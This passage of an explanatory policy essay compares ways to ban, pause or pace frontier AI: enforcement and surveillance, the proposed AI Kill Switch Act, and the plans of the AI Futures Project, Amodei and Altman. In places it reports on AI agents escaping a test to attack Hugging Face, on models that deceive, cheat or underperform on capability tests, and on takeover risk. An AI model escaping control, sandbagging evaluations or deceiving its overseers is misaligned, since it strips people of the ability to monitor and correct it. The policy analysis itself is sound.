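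Access rules have a mixed record. In 1956 the American government made the telephone monopoly Bell license all its existing patents free of charge. Martin Watzinger and colleagues found that this produced a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. Bell still controlled the telecommunications market and could shut rivals out, so the patents did little to help them. Access to a leading company's AI model might likewise help hospitals or engineering firms much more than a rival developer such as Cohere.

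*Engineering the future* suggests that governments and non-profit organisations develop their own AI, that AI companies pay the people whose data they use, and that a public fund hold shares in the companies and pay dividends. The fund would work under any pause, because it would share out the leaders' profits without challenging their position. Public computing power would help competition more under a cap than under a freeze. Under a cap, a university or small company could use it to reach the leaders' level, while under a freeze they could only run or study existing models. The essay argues that open weights are unlikely to spread power much, since Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate operating systems despite free alternatives.

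An expiry date on the limits would stop a temporary advantage from becoming permanent by default, but governments can extend it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally had a 25-year term. When that term ended in 1995, the members made the treaty permanent, although the five recognised nuclear powers still had their weapons.

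## Would enforcing a ban give governments too much power?

A government would need new powers to inspect, forbid and punish in order to stop the leading AI companies and keep them from profiting from the ban. People worry about these powers for three reasons, and a ban that avoids one problem could still have another. The government might have to watch ordinary citizens to catch illegal AI work. It might keep the strongest AI for its own military and intelligence services. Or it might enforce the rules only against companies it dislikes.

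### Watching chips and watching people

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the best-known argument that a dangerous technology could require mass surveillance. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop every small group from breaking the law, nobody can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

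Bostrom imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If one person in a million were willing to use one whatever the punishment, the world would have about 8,000 would-be bombers, and the police would have to stop them all before they acted. He sketches a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a necklace of cameras and microphones, software screens the recordings, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. It would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

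He doesn't recommend building it. He considers the hypothesis an open question and warns that even a system on standby would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests starting with narrower measures, such as background checks in certain biology laboratories.

Only a few companies and states can train frontier AI, so it is not yet much like the nuclear weapon that Bostrom imagines anyone could make with glass and a battery. Where the danger comes from the incentives of states, he thinks states need a way to enforce agreements with one another. He is much less sure that watching their own citizens would help. For now, his argument supports inspectors and treaties more than constant surveillance of individuals.

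Critics of an indefinite pause argued in 2023 that enforcing it would require more government power over time. On one estimate of how much computation the human brain does, developers might eventually train human-level AI with about 10²⁴ FLOP. That much computation cost around $1 million at the time, and it is also the upper limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Even if a ban made chips eleven times as expensive, falling prices could cancel the increase in about a decade. Better methods come largely from small experiments and published ideas, so stopping them would mean policing what people now consider free speech. Any country that stayed outside the ban could become very rich, and governments have never managed to close tax havens, even though the incentive to run one is smaller. The critics concluded that a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly need a worldwide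 police state, and perhaps a war to create it, though they said they were unsure.

The comparison with tax havens is loose, because a tax haven needs no scarce equipment, while a country training frontier AI would need chips from a supply chain that treaty members could control. The assumption that chips would keep getting cheaper is also doubtful if governments controlled the factories. The point about methods is harder to answer.

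In *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that governments already ban dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons, and that nuclear treaties did not lead to totalitarianism. They think a ban need not intrude on the average person's life any more than nuclear controls do, because building a leading AI model now takes a huge number of specialised chips. But they say this depends on the world acting now. They accept that if chips and methods keep improving, a laptop might be enough for meaningful AI development in perhaps ten years.

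At the rate of progress that Epoch AI estimated in 2024, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would need about three by then. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they think it would be wrong to try. This is one reason they would also restrict research.

Restricting research would protect most people's privacy at the expense of the researchers'. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* lists measures a halt might need, including tracking key researchers' locations and employers and monitoring their computers. It also lists limits on sales of personal computers and gaming chips, but only as a possibility if dangerous AI comes to need very little computation or if advanced models have already spread. Governments could start tracking researchers with existing technology, whereas nobody has a working prototype for monitoring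 consumer hardware.

This would be a serious intrusion on the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the relevant skills, who would work under something like a security clearance without having applied for one. Everyone else might notice little for several years. But if the limits on research failed, governments would eventually have to choose between giving up the ban and searching people's homes. A law could settle that choice in advance by requiring a new vote before enforcement could extend to home computers.

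### If armies are exempt

Laws on AI often exempt the state's own security work. The European Union's AI Act, for example, doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A ban with the same exemption would still mean fewer developers, and so fewer chances for an accident. But an exempt government project could hire the researchers and buy the chips that companies were no longer allowed to use. It would also work in secret, without outside evaluators or customers to notice when something went wrong.

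An exemption for armies would also ruin an agreement between rivals. If the American and Chinese armies could both go on training stronger models, the two countries would still be racing, and each would know less about the other's progress.

The more ambitious proposals do bind governments. Under the draft treaty, each country promises neither to carry out forbidden training runs nor to permit them on its territory. Yudkowsky and Soares also want treaties that bar governments themselves from building superintelligence. The draft treaty lets its technical body approve exceptions for work it considers safe, including runs above the limit, but either the United States or China could veto them. The veto would protect each from an exception that favoured the other, but it wouldn't protect anyone else if the two agreed to exempt themselves.

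National bills tend to be narrower. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, covers only companies that offer a model to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The bill would not cover a model that the Pentagon built and ran for itself.

### Rules that officials can bend

Some rules would be easier than others for a government to use against a particular company. The AI Futures Project compares limits on computation with a system in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government sets a maximum, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. A computation limit would apply equally to every frontier company. An official could still take a bribe to ignore a violation, but investigators could check the decision against the records. Bias would be harder to prove in risk estimates, for example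 if assessors put one company at 1.2% and another at 0.8%.

The table compares several rules in this respect. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Rule | What officials have to decide | Room for favouritism |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on training FLOP | How much computation a run used | Small |
| Minimum share of chips for serving customers | Which work counts as serving customers | Small |
| List of approved training methods | Which methods are safe | Large |
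| Maximum level of risk | How likely a company is to cause a catastrophe | Large |
| Emergency shutdown | Whether an incident has happened and what response it deserves | Large |

Despite this, the AI Futures Project considers the risk limit the best of its options if competent people run it, because, unlike a FLOP limit, it rewards companies for using safer methods. To reduce bias, the project would average the estimates of several assessors and give each assessor the same weight for every company. This would reduce the influence of one corrupt assessor, but it wouldn't protect against a government that chose all the assessors.

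Even a numerical limit leaves officials some discretion. Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body could immediately change the FLOP limits or the boundaries of forbidden research if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council approved it. The American and Chinese inspectors who approve medium-sized training runs could each refuse to approve one. A government could also enforce a clear limit unevenly, by inspecting one company every week and another once a year.

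The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models is a real example of an order that named a single company. This doesn't prove spite, since those models may have been the most dangerous ones available, but an outsider would have trouble telling whether the motive was spite or safety.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The bill would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to restrict or shut down a model, but it would not ban AI development. In late November it was still in committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the new members arrive in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

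Under the US AI Kill Switch Bill, the company would carry out the order itself. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that officials would get no direct access to its servers and no universal switch. The bill covers models that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, and the response would have to be proportionate to the incident.

However, the definition of an incident is very broad. It includes unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. It also includes a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, however little harm it does. A coding assistant that cheated on a customer's task might qualify. The secretary would also rewrite the definitions of covered companies and models every year, so the financial thresholds could change without a vote in Congress.

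A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Defying the order could cost up to $20 million a day. At that maximum, 25 days of defiance would cost the smallest covered company as much as its entire qualifying revenue. The bill requires a report to Congress on each order but sets no deadline for the report and no expiration date for the order.

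One clause would also affect users, by requiring companies to be able to suspend any account that the secretary identified as posing a risk of breaking the law or the product's terms of service. An emergency order could include such a suspension. A government could misuse that power against a newspaper or campaign group that relied on AI, although it would first have to determine that an incident had occurred.

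In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said officials were "far more likely" to use the measure in the wrong ways than to stop an emergency with it. Nobody can test that prediction yet, but the bill is poorly suited to its purpose. It excludes incidents during structured testing, and the Hugging Face attack began in a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. A lawyer might argue that the test ended when the agents escaped, but the model would still have been unavailable to customers. Congress could improve the bill by extending it to unreleased models, requiring a minimum level of harm, and making each order expire unless a court renewed it.

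### What the Constitution might forbid

An American ban would probably face a lawsuit immediately. Brookings argued in 2023 that no federal or state body had clear legal authority to order a moratorium on training. Congress could create that authority, though its power to regulate commerce has limits. Brookings also raised the First Amendment, which protects the right to receive information as well as the right to speak. A company could argue that the right to receive information lets it train a large model on data it obtained lawfully, which Brookings considered a good but untested argument.

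That argument is about data, and a limit on computation might survive it. The government licenses radio transmitters, for instance, even though people use them to speak. A ban on research looks more vulnerable because it would stop people from publishing ideas and code. In 2000, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code.

The closest precedent is a 1979 case in which the US government persuaded a federal judge to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper had printed similar information. So a judge may accept censorship if the danger seems great enough, but the government would have to show that an algorithm was comparable to a bomb. China's government faces no similar obstacle in its courts, so Washington could find it hard to promise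 Beijing an equally strict ban on research.

### The power that AI could give to a few people

Governments could also end up with too much power if nobody restricts AI. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that anyone who seizes a country has always needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI that could do their jobs would remove this check. The paper describes three dangers: a leader could replace staff with AI that obeys only the leader, someone could build a secret loyalty into models that others later use, and a small group could keep the most powerful capabilities to itself.

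Scher and colleagues defend their treaty with a similar argument. They accept that governments could abuse chip registers and the tracking of researchers, but they expect far worse from the present course, in which perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. This comparison holds only if superintelligence is coming and would obey its owners. Someone who expects neither has no reason to accept the treaty's surveillance as the lesser evil. The treaty's supporters also point out that the American government already conducts extensive surveillance, including of Americans. The powers therefore wouldn't be entirely new, but this is unlikely to reassure people who object to the existing ones.

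Even without a ban, an AI race might bring heavy surveillance. If a dangerous model spread to home computers, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests that governments might consider cutting off parts of the power grid or using electromagnetic weapons to disable electronics over a wide area. Bostrom argues that a surveillance system built carefully in calm times might prevent a worse one from being built in a panic.

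Voters, courts and disobedient officials can undo an inspection regime as long as the government still depends on people to run it. They might not be able to remove a ruler whose AI had replaced those people. This difference favours a ban, provided it binds the government too. A ban that exempted the army would remove the private competitors and leave one group with exclusive access to the strongest AI. Davidson and his co-authors warn that such access is one of the conditions for a coup.

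## What lies between a ban and an unrestricted race?

Some people who doubt that a ban could hold, or who dislike the powers it would need, want to slow AI development without stopping it. Others would mostly leave developers alone and make society harder to damage.

### Four ways to pace the leading companies

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published four tentative options for American law, which its members had worked out in about a week. All four options rely on auditors with wide access inside the companies. The auditors could be officials or independent, government-certified firms. AI could do some of the checking, since a company can wipe an AI auditor's memory afterwards to protect its secrets.

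The simplest option is a temporary halt on improving frontier models, including those a company keeps to itself. The government could require companies to use their chips only to serve customers and leave any spare ones idle. Auditors would then only have to confirm that the work on the chips came from customers. The group thinks the government could order this with almost no preparation, but sees it as a stopgap. Companies could prepare large amounts of training data before the halt began, and their engineers would go on finding cheaper ways to run existing models.

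A longer-lasting rule would divide each company's computing power, reserving, for example, at least 70% for customers and 25% for safety research. A company might try to cheat by having a customer generate training data with its model and sell the data back. The group would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' conversations.

Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so the AI Futures Project would make companies publish the code and results of everything they ran on the chips reserved for safety research, with a few approved exceptions. A company that used those chips to improve its models would spend its own resources on work that also helped its rivals. But companies might keep their best methods out of their safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less useful. The group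 would start with a safety share of about 5%, small enough to do little harm if companies misused all of it.

With the remaining 5%, a company with two million chips could still do a training run like Astra's. If its stock of chips doubled every six months, 5% would equal the whole original stock after 26 months. The government would have to keep adjusting the shares based on tests of how capable the models were, and companies might make their models underperform on those tests. Most of the extra time gained from a fixed share would also come early on, when the models are less dangerous and less useful for safety research.

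Another option would let companies use AI for AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. This rule would have the most effect if AI were speeding up its own development, so people who doubt this will happen have little reason to oppose it. The public would also get new models before developers could use them to build better ones. Auditors would have to read records of what the models did and decide which tasks counted as AI research. Exceptions for safety work would be useful, but companies could easily pass off forbidden work as safety work.

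The group most favours the limit on risk as judged by outside assessors, which would cap the risk of an irreversible AI takeover at an average of about 1% a month. A company could stay under the limit by using safer methods or by withdrawing a model it caught misbehaving.

That maximum is very high. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month, the chance of a takeover would reach 40% after about 17 months. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allows aircraft at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, and 1% a month is about 14,000 times that. The AI Futures Project doubts that companies could easily do better while AI was improving so quickly. The estimates could also be badly wrong, especially with companies pressing the assessors for lower ones. If each risk estimated at 1% were really 5%, the chance of a takeover would reach 40% in little more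 than three months. The limit would also give companies little reason to do safety research that becomes useful only years later.

The group would start with the halt, then move to either the compute shares or the nine-month rule, and adopt the risk limit once assessors were ready. It is confident that strong pacing should begin by the time companies would rather fire all their human programmers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether strong pacing would be worthwhile already, but all want trials now.

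### What the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI want

Dario Amodei opposed a pause in 2023 because he saw no good use for the time. In his September essay, he compares studying the models of that period to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers now have something to study, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

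Amodei's essay proposes three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of AI development, and governments would seek agreements with China and other authoritarian states. The evaluators would have roughly an employee's access and check what Amodei calls "nuts and bolts", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. METR agreed to do this at Anthropic in October. In November it reported that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

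Evaluators can report such a finding, but they can't make the company slow down. Amodei compares them to supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026) objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties.

The outline of 30 November partly answers this by asking for legal force. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains its five principles. Companies would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model when they began training it, when they began using it internally, and before they released it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the authorities could block training, internal use or release if the risk to society was unacceptable. Evaluators inside the companies would become compulsory. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90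 days before using a substantially more capable model to help improve the next one, and an agency could extend the wait. The authorities could also stop a model that reached a given level of capability without matching safeguards. States could pass stricter laws, and a company that obeyed the rules would still be liable for harm it carelessly caused.

Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. If each model helps to build the next, a 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations a year. The nine-month rule would allow one or two, and the 14 days that Anthropic is trying out would allow 26. These waits matter little while a new generation takes a year to build, but they would matter a great deal if AI cut that to a few weeks. A wait limits the number of generations but not how much each one improves, so companies might save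 up improvements for a bigger jump. They could also keep using the previous model while they wait.

Anthropic exempts safety work from its own wait, and Tech Trenches complains that the company decides what counts. A law could let an agency decide instead, but Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, considers the regulator the weak point of Amodei's plan. According to Freedom Bunker, he objects that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI without addressing how to control the officials who could switch it off. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticises Amodei from the opposite position. He supports keeping state laws and liability, but considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence.

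The plan may also arrive too late. Responding to an earlier essay, Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* pointed out that California took almost three years after ChatGPT appeared to pass a fairly light transparency law, while Amodei expected powerful AI within one or two. Amodei has since dropped the idea that transparency is enough for now, and in June he called for binding tests modelled on the FAA's. But Congress hasn't passed them, and he wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime. Voluntary limits on the speed of AI development tend to include exceptions. The limit suggested in Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* would lapse if it let a demonstrably less careful competitor get ahead, which is a common situation in a race.

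Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want a limit on how capable AI becomes compared with people. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding, as The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports. The limit could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) adds that they would start with thresholds that developers could pass only after showing that their safeguards were adequate and, above all, that people could still monitor the model. Altman calls this a high-level idea and says its details will matter a lot.

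OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The company reports its logarithm, the average of

−ln(p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the word, or piece of a word, that actually came next. Lower scores are better. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, these correspond to typical probabilities of 37% and 40%. A model at about 0.76, or 47%, began solving long-standing problems in mathematics after an upgrade. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be.

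In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should use perplexity scores to compare models and set shared safety standards. They would agree not to pass a certain score until they had, for example, a better way to monitor a model's reasoning. He named no first limit or date. Microsoft's AI chief says that different companies' scores aren't directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Companies train on different data and divide text into different pieces. A common test could reduce that problem, but the score also covers only pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, score about the same. A limit at GPT-4's score would have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between, because that progress came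 from later stages of training.

The score also can't show how a model compares with people. At most, developers could use it to decide when to stop and check what a model can do. Since nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score, developers would need to stop well before the abilities they feared appeared.

### Preparing for AI instead of restricting it

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that safety does not depend on keeping powerful AI in a few hands. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the economy because organisations had to learn how to use them. They expect AI to follow the same pattern, especially where mistakes are dangerous, which should give society time to adapt.

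Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restrictions on who may have AI are hard to enforce, concentrate power, and leave everyone unprepared when a restricted model gets out. They would rather build resilience, the ability to withstand misuse and recover from it. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords, but an email filter can catch the attempted theft. Programmers can also use AI to find and repair software flaws before criminals exploit them. Under their proposal, governments would collect reports of accidents, protect whistleblowers and strengthen defences that are useful whoever owns the AI.

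The attack on Hugging Face gives this view some support, because the company needed an open model to analyse the attack. But the agents came from inside OpenAI, so slow adoption by hospitals and banks would not have protected anyone from them. AI companies also adopt their own products with the least delay, and the people most worried about runaway AI expect it to start there.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a more active version in 2023 called defensive acceleration, or d/acc. He wants people to speed up technologies that favour defenders over attackers, such as better vaccines, air filters that remove viruses, and software mathematically proven to lack certain flaws. He prefers defences that don't require a central authority, since an authority strong enough to protect everyone could also oppress them.

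In January 2025 Buterin considered what to do if this proved too slow. He would first make people who use, deploy or develop AI liable for the harm it does. In case that wasn't enough, he also suggested a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Large AI chips would need new digital signatures from several international bodies every week to keep working. The same signatures would unlock every chip, so officials could not switch off one company's chips and leave another's running.

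If a 99% cut fell evenly on all chips, a company with two million would be left with the equivalent of 20,000, and a training run like Astra's would take it 20 to 30 months instead of four to six. The cut would also end most of the AI services people use. It would work only if manufacturers had already built the lock into most chips, which they haven't.

Critics doubt that defences will be ready in time. A vaccine has to go through trials and then reach billions of people, and thousands of hospitals and power companies must install a software fix, while an attacker needs to find only one that hasn't. In September Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. A rich company can strengthen its defences quickly if it makes them a priority. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic found and fixed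 more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems during its training delay, but a small hospital could hardly do the same. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* mentions that slower AI development might allow time to improve security around biology laboratories, so pacing and resilience can support each other.

A defence against loss of control is harder to describe. Filters and vaccines protect against known kinds of attack, but an AI that could outthink its developers might look for whatever they had left unprotected. The computer scientist Boaz Barak hopes that well-behaved AIs can stay ahead of badly behaved ones and keep them too weak to endanger the world. According to Mowshowitz in *Being Against Handoverism*, this would still require a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set one. If so, resilience would also depend on some kind of pacing.

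### Comparing the measures

The table assumes that pacing rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

| Measure | What someone must check | Effect on newcomers | If the danger is larger than expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary halt | That chips serve only customers | They can catch up | Work has already stopped, but pressure to resume grows |
| Compute shares | Every large use of a company's chips | They can catch up until the rule covers them | The government can raise the customers' share to 100% |
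| Models at least nine months old for AI research | What each model is used for | Leaders lose the early use of their best models | The government can lengthen the wait |
| Risk limit | A forecast of catastrophe | Weaker models should pass more easily | Companies must stop, if the assessors notice |
| Amodei's evaluators, tests and power to halt | Models, training and safeguards | Costs weigh more on small companies | The government can stop a model |
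| Amodei's 60 to 90 day wait | The same as for the nine-month rule | Small unless they make a large advance | An agency can extend it |
| Altman and Brockman's limit | Capability, on a scale that nobody has agreed | They can catch up | The limit holds only if it is below the danger |
| Resilience | Little at AI companies, but much in the rest of society | Good, because AI stays widely available | Nobody can recall models already released |
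| Defensive acceleration | Little, unless governments want the chip lock | Good until a cut, which hits everyone | Governments can cut computing power, if the lock exists |

The compute shares look fair to newcomers only because of the assumption stated above the table. A start-up with no product has no customers to serve, so a 70% rule would leave most of its chips idle. It would need an exemption until it approached the frontier, by which time it might seriously compete with the leaders. The nine-month rule would be better for a start-up, because the models already on sale would be at least as good for its research as those the leaders could use for theirs.

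Pacing AI development needs fewer inspectors than a worldwide ban, since they can work inside a handful of known companies. But an American pacing rule, like an American pause, is weaker if China doesn't follow.

A government could start with a mild rule such as compute shares and later tighten it to a complete halt, because it would already have auditors who could enforce one. A resilience policy is harder to reverse if it involves publishing the strongest models. Governments could avoid most of this problem by improving defences everywhere while developers kept the weights of their newest models private for a time, though Narayanan and Kapoor would object that this still leaves the best AI in a few hands.
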